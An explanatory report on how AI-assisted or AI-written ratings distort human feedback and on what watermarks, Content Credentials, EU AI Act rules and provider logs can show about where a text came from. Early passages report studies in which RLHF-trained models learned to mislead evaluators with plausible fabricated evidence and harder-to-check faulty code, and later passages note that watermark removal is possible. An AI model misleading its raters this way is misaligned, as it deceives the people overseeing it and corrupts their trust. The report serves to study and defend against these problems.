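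| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Training barely increased the number of correct outputs in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved more outputs afterward. In the first row, they ended up doing worse than chance.

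The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained model's outputs, but those outputs were harder to check. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, evaluators accepted a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests, though they had rejected an earlier version that passed 58%.

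Recognizing AI writing would not have helped, because the right answers came from a model as well as the wrong ones.

### A disputed experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the claim that ordinary training caused this. They examined the code and found that the reading experiment cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

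When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%. With the stories cut short again, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The first author of the original paper told them that cutting the stories reflected how human judges had worked in an earlier study. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentioned the choice.

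This objection to the paper's main conclusion is serious but limited. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, not the part with human evaluators. They found a smaller flaw in the programming task, where about 30% of problem descriptions had been cut short. They also accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people.

The evidence about the evaluators still holds. Even before the disputed training, they approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Those questions may have been unusually hard, since both versions of the model had failed them. But the evaluators were experienced, were paid for accuracy and had more time than a typical leaderboard user, who may spend about a minute on a vote. The experiment also shows what happens when a model learns from a judge who cannot check the facts, whether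 or not that was the intention. Real raters are often in that position when they assess an answer about medicine or law.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found a similar weakness without any special training. Its evaluators tended to judge dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Such answers sometimes hid contradictions and factual errors from the evaluators.

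### Making ratings more reliable

Each problem needs its own remedy. Checking raters' identities, for example, keeps out many bots but does nothing about convincing mistakes.

In an open letter, Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company verifies raters with "bank-grade" identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and software that looks for non-human behavior throughout a study. Bradley says the software was 100% accurate in internal testing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that nobody has independently tested such measures against people trying to evade them. A verified rater can still copy a question into a chatbot. For the most important ratings, a developer can have raters work under supervision, which costs more but covers both risks.

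Technical obstacles have mixed effects. When *A Penny for Your Prompts* blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers such as "yes" to open questions. On Prolific, none of the 50 participants who were asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. That difference could well be chance, but the request is easy to add.

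Fast answers are a poor sign of AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use took unusually fast answers as a clue. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users were if anything slower, taking a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

Asking raters to explain some of their choices may be a better way to detect AI agents among them than recording only clicks. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found that no single check reliably caught every AI agent, but free-text answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or multiple-choice answers.

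Developers can mix in test questions whose answers they already know. Westwood's agent shows that these will not stop a capable model, but they do catch careless people. They may also catch some AI users. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest.

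Test items can also show how often raters approve mistakes. Suppose raters approve 90% of answers known to be correct and 50% of answers with a planted error. If they approve 70% of a new model's answers, then about (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 50%, of those answers are correct. This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the model's own. If they are easier to notice, the raters will seem more accurate than they are.

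When the correct answers are unknown, researchers can compare raters with each other. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring raters on the information they provide beyond what a model could supply. Two raters who agree only where a chatbot would have given the same answer add little information. An honest rater whose opinions happen to match the chatbot's might also score badly.

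The most direct way to avoid rewarding convincing mistakes is to reward correctness where a program can measure it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness rather than on an imitation of human judgment, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This method suits mathematics, code with thorough tests and questions with known answers. A program cannot measure whether a letter is tactful or a story is moving, and human preferences are most useful for such questions.

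A model could help raters by criticizing answers, writing tests or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues list several such methods but note that researchers have seldom tested them on subtle, misleading errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* gives reason for caution, because raters may adopt the model's opinion and then appear to confirm it independently.

An assistant's help is safer when it gives the rater something to check, such as a test that the program fails or the sentence in the passage that contradicts the answer. Raters can also record a verdict before they see the assistant's work and another afterwards. On questions with known answers, comparing the two shows whether the assistant corrected the raters' mistakes or introduced new ones.

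## What can an audit conclude from marks of origin?

A mark can show that a particular company's model processed a text, but a missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote it. A provenance audit checks where texts came from and what processed them. It relies on marks and records instead of judging whether the writing seems human. People carry out such audits for different reasons:

- A regulator wants to know whether a company marks the text that its models generate.
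- A publisher wants to know whether a person wrote a submission.
- A developer wants to know whether a dataset is human-written before using it to train or test models.

The regulator looks for marks that should be there. The publisher and the developer usually hope to find no marks, so they have to decide how much they can conclude if they don't find any.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,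 and content published before the rules applied needs no label, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a visible label if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes responsibility. The article may still contain an invisible watermark, because the company that supplied the model has its own duty under Article 50(2).

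The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the law's general terms into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. According to the Commission, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate.

For text, the Code's main commitments are these:

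- Signatories watermark free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, when it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Shorter text is exempt because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length.
- Text inside a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, gets both a watermark and signed metadata.
- Signatories provide a free way to detect their marks, but may limit access to text watermark detection to verified experts until the technology improves.

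The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must test their marks against paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. If a company's test detects 80% of its 200-token passages, as OpenAI's did for psychology, there is no official threshold to compare that rate with.

Some AI output needs no mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* include standard editing among the exceptions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also lists translations, source code and short outputs such as captions. Another firm, William Fry, says that correcting grammar needs no mark, but a paraphrase that changes the meaning, style or structure does.

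Companies can mark more than the law requires. For instance, Claude's translations carry a watermark although the guidelines exempt them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release people drafted could carry an AI mark because someone used Claude to translate or tidy it.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also applies from 2 August 2026 but covers less. Makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free public tool that detects them. The Act does not require marks in text, so an unmarked essay is not evidence that a company has broken it.

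### Who marks text, and who can check it

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marks also appear when customers use these models through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, users cannot turn the watermark off. However, text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words.

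In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Rijo reports that API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, but that it is off by default. This leaves customers who build products on OpenAI's models to decide how to meet their own obligations. On 6 November, the company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm whether the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

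Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini (樊) and has released software that lets other developers add the same kind of watermark (InfoQ, 2026). Developers can't use this software to test for Gemini's own watermark, because that requires Google's key. Information Age lists Google and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the EU's rules.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. The kind of watermark described earlier is added by the program that picks each token, so anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them with a different program that leaves it out. Mistral's new watermark, for example, is added at this sampling stage. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover Article 50, so a company that sells a product built on a downloaded model still has to mark its output. But no technical barrier stops a person from generating unmarked text on their own computer.

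Testing for text watermarks is more restricted than adding them. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Researchers and expert organizations can apply to OpenAI for access to its detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. OpenAI has kept it off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

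Restricting access to the test keeps careless users from treating a result as proof, and makes it harder for someone to edit a text repeatedly until its mark disappears. But a writer accused of using AI may then be unable to run the test the accuser relies on. Under the Code, anyone who tests a text can ask for a digitally signed result that includes a timestamp and a hash, a short string calculated from the exact content. The writer can then at least confirm which version the accuser tested.

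An auditor currently has to use a separate detector for each company. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this by building a shared detector, using a standard way to route each query to the right company, or adding to the text a public "signpost" that identifies the detector to use. Signposts could also reduce false flags, which accumulate when an auditor tests one text for many companies' marks. But if editing removed the signpost, the auditor would again have to try every detector.

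### Why Content Credentials suit files

Content Credentials solve a different problem from watermarks. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include software companies, camera manufacturers and news organizations. A simplified version works like this:

1. A program creates or edits a file and writes a statement about what it did.
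2. It calculates a hash of the file's contents.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a private key that only the company holds, then attaches them to the file.
4. A checker uses public information to confirm the signature, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

If someone changes a file's contents, its new hash will not match the signed one. Anyone can run this check without learning Anthropic's private key, so the company can offer a free public checker for files while keeping its text detector restricted. A valid signature is practically impossible to produce by chance, whereas a watermark test always has some false positive rate.

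A credential records only what a tool did. Claude may attach one to a file it merely converted, so a valid credential does not show that Claude created the contents.

The main weakness of a signed credential is that it is stored alongside the contents rather than in them. If someone copies three paragraphs from a signed PDF into an email, the credential is not copied with them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that uploads, screenshots and changes of file format can also remove credentials. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives no definite conclusion when it finds neither a credential nor a watermark in an image. A watermark survives copying, so the Code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text.

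### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 texts, of which 300 are AI-written. Models that add watermarks wrote 180 of those (60%). Editing and short length make some watermarks hard to detect, so the auditor's tests identify 144 of the 180 (80%). If we ignore false positives for now, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 144 | 156 |
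| Human-written | 0 | 700 |

Of the 856 texts without a mark, 156 are AI-written, which is more than half of all the AI texts. Finding no mark therefore only lowers the chance that a text is AI-written from 30% to 18%.

In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *c* is the share of AI texts that come from marked models, and *s* is the share of their marks that survive and are detectable, then

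chance that an unmarked text is AI-written = *b*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *bcs*).

The table keeps the AI share at 30% and changes the other two figures.

| AI texts from marked models | Marks that survive | AI texts found | Chance that an unmarked text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 18% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 15% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 4% |

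In this example, persuading every company to mark its text would help much more than making the watermark impossible to remove. If the watermark always survived but coverage stayed at 60%, 15% of unmarked texts would still be AI-written. The row with 17% survival uses the detection rate that OpenAI reported after replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms. At that rate, a missing mark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

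Average figures also overstate how well the test works when someone has a reason to hide AI use. Such a person can rewrite the text or use a model that leaves no mark. Suppose 30% of suspicious submissions are AI-written, 20% of those come from models that mark their text, and 30% of those marks survive. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that a submission is AI-written only from 30% to 29%.

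Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but the four-outcome table's zero for marked human texts is optimistic. With a 1% false positive rate, about seven of the 700 human texts would match by chance, and roughly 95% of marked texts would be AI-written. Forgery could add more marked human texts.

Ordinary AI assistance may matter more than either. If 70 of the 700 human writers used a marked model to translate their finished work, and 80% of those marks survived, the auditor would find 56 marked translations alongside the 144 marked texts that AI wrote from scratch. The watermark test would be right that a marked model chose the words in all 200, but 28% of them would be translations of a person's work.

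### The regulator can make its own texts

A regulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by generating the test texts itself with the company's model and checking them before anyone edits them. If the detector finds no mark, that is direct evidence that the system failed to add one or that the detector failed to find it.

The sample should cover several subjects, languages and lengths above 200 tokens, because a watermark that works on essays may fail on mathematics. If a company marks text only in the EU, the regulator needs an account there. The regulator should also run the detector on texts that people wrote before the system existed, because a detector that flags everything would find every mark.

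A moderate sample can expose a serious fault. Suppose a company reports that it detects 95% of unedited passages of a certain kind, and the regulator generates 200 such passages. The regulator should find about 190 marks, with a standard deviation of three. Finding only 170 would be more than six standard deviations below the expected number, too far to attribute to chance. The regulator could not tell from the count alone whether the watermark was weak or the product sometimes left it off, but the company must provide documentation and access to its tools when the authorities make a reasoned request.

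A poor result does not by itself prove a breach, because the law requires marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code gives no passing score. Comparing several companies on the same tasks would give the regulator a better idea of what is feasible than each company's own benchmark would.

Unmarked texts collected from websites are much weaker evidence against a company. Even if a regulator knows that ChatGPT wrote a particular article, someone may have generated it before the deadline or outside the EU, or edited out the mark. The article could also be a translation, which needs no mark. Web samples are more useful for finding problems that the regulator can then try to reproduce.

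### A publisher needs the author's account

A publisher cannot generate the submission again and seldom knows which tools the author used, so finding no mark should change its opinion very little. In the example above, the odds of AI authorship would still be 156 to 700, or about 0.22 to 1.

Stronger evidence can outweigh the absence of a watermark. Suppose the same submission triggers a detector that catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. If those rates hold for this kind of writing and the detector's result is independent of the watermark check, the odds rise to about 218 to 1. The author could not reasonably rebut the flag by citing the missing watermark.

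If an audit finds no watermark in a text and a detector does not flag it, the two results together are weaker evidence of human authorship than they may seem, because the same rewriting can cause both. A humanizer that replaces many of the words may remove a watermark and hide the patterns that a detector looks for. Treating the results as independent would then overstate the chance that a person wrote the text.

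If the publisher finds a mark, it has good reason to ask the author about AI use, but not yet to reject the work. Claude may only have translated the author's own work. Or the author may have used a writing app without knowing that it ran on Claude, since Anthropic's marks also appear in text that other companies' products get through the API. Drafts in the original language would support a claim of translation far better than another watermark test.

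### Is the dataset human-written?

A developer can run watermark tests on a whole dataset and delete every text with a mark. In the example of 1,000 texts, this would leave 856, of which 18% would still be AI-written. The filtered dataset would contain less AI-written text, but the developer still could not accurately describe it as human-written.

Finding no mark is even less informative for text collected before August 2026, because neither Claude nor ChatGPT had yet added watermarks. By July, Bestvater and colleagues had found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release. If 35% of a collection from that period is AI-written, 5% of the AI texts come from models that add marks, and 80% of those marks survive, then finding no mark would lower the chance that a text is AI-written from 35% to 34%.

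A developer may not be allowed to run the tests. A university research group fits Anthropic's list of eligible organizations, but a commercial company that checks other people's text may not. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* describes the summaries of training content that the company publishes under a different part of the law. A developer can use such summaries to disclose AI text that it knowingly used, but not AI text that it collected by accident.

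Marks can help estimate the AI share of a collection. If 14.4% of the texts have marks, and the tests find 48% of all AI texts, the estimated AI share is 14.4/48, or 30%. This estimate is fragile because the developer must know how much AI text comes from marked models. The 48% figure assumes that 60% does. If only 40% did, the tests would find 32% of AI texts, and the estimated AI share would rise to 45%. It is safer to conclude that, apart from chance matches and forgeries, at least 14.4% of the texts passed through a marked model.

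A date from before ChatGPT's release is better evidence that a person wrote a text, although earlier programs did generate some text. The date an independent archive saved a page is more trustworthy than the date on the page, because the owner may have changed the words since. A developer who uses only old text misses new events, new slang and anything written by people who started publishing later.

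### Does AI text damage training data?

How much this matters depends on what the dataset is for. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got worse over the generations, and rare features of the original data tended to disappear first. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round made the decline much smaller.

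The experiment with no original data resembles a world in which each year's AI text replaces everything written before, whereas the web mostly accumulates text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., also 2024) reports that small language models got worse when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

They also showed why in a simple statistical model, linear regression. When each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. When data accumulates, each generation has a smaller influence on the total, and the error is at most

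1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64,

times that of the first. The proof does not cover large language models directly, but it explains how adding synthetic data can cause some harm without leading to collapse.

Some synthetic text can help train models. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different data mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style synthetic data used alone did worse. The researchers produced their synthetic text deliberately, so the benefit may not extend to unlabeled AI pages published to attract clicks.

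These results weaken the claim that any AI text ruins a training set. The case for checking for AI text is stronger when the dataset is supposed to measure people. For example, if some of the ratings in a preference dataset secretly come from a model, the data can show a human preference that does not exist. Similarly, a study of how English is changing would mistake chatbots' habits for those of human writers if its sample included undetected AI text.

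Tests of AI detectors have the same problem. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes, but AI wrote 2% of the texts labeled as human in its test. The detector will flag those texts, and the researchers will report a false positive rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to lower that rate will make the detector miss more AI text.

Watermarks may allow a different kind of audit, in which someone checks whether a model was trained on marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues reported that they could detect such training even when watermarked text made up only 5% of the training data. This could help a company that watermarks its chatbot's answers find out whether a competitor trained a model on them. The method cannot detect training on unwatermarked AI text.

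### Signed records and providers' logs

Marks of AI origin can be evidence that a model took part in the work. Their absence, however many are missing, is weaker evidence that a person did it. For equally good evidence of that, an auditor needs records of the person working.

A word processor could log each change with its time and then sign the log, as some cameras sign photographs. The log would hold the same kind of evidence as a version history, and the signature would show that nobody had altered it later.

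A signature protects the log, but it would not prove that the ideas were the writer's. A person can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into the word processor, and software can imitate typing, as Westwood's survey agent did. For a small, important dataset, a developer can supervise the writers, as it can with raters.

Keystroke logs are also intrusive, and a missing log, like missing drafts, is only weak evidence of AI use.

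AI companies could also keep logs of what their models generate. An auditor would submit a text, and the company would search its logs for a match. The search can find a text even after edits that destroy a watermark, because it can compare meaning as well as exact words. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a database of 15 million generated texts. The search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased AI texts while wrongly matching 1% of human ones. A large chatbot service would have to search far more text, which costs more and makes coincidental matches more likely.

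An auditor would also need to check the date of a match. If someone published an essay on Monday and asked a chatbot to repeat it on Tuesday, the log would contain the essay even though a person wrote it. The auditor would catch this by comparing the time of the output with the time of the earliest independent copy.

The European Commission's Code treats logging as an optional addition to watermarks, not a substitute. It limits logs to the system's output, requires short retention periods and gives users control over what the company stores. These rules protect people who use chatbots for private matters, but they also mean that the company may have deleted the relevant record or never kept it. An auditor who finds no match in the logs therefore cannot conclude that a person wrote the text.
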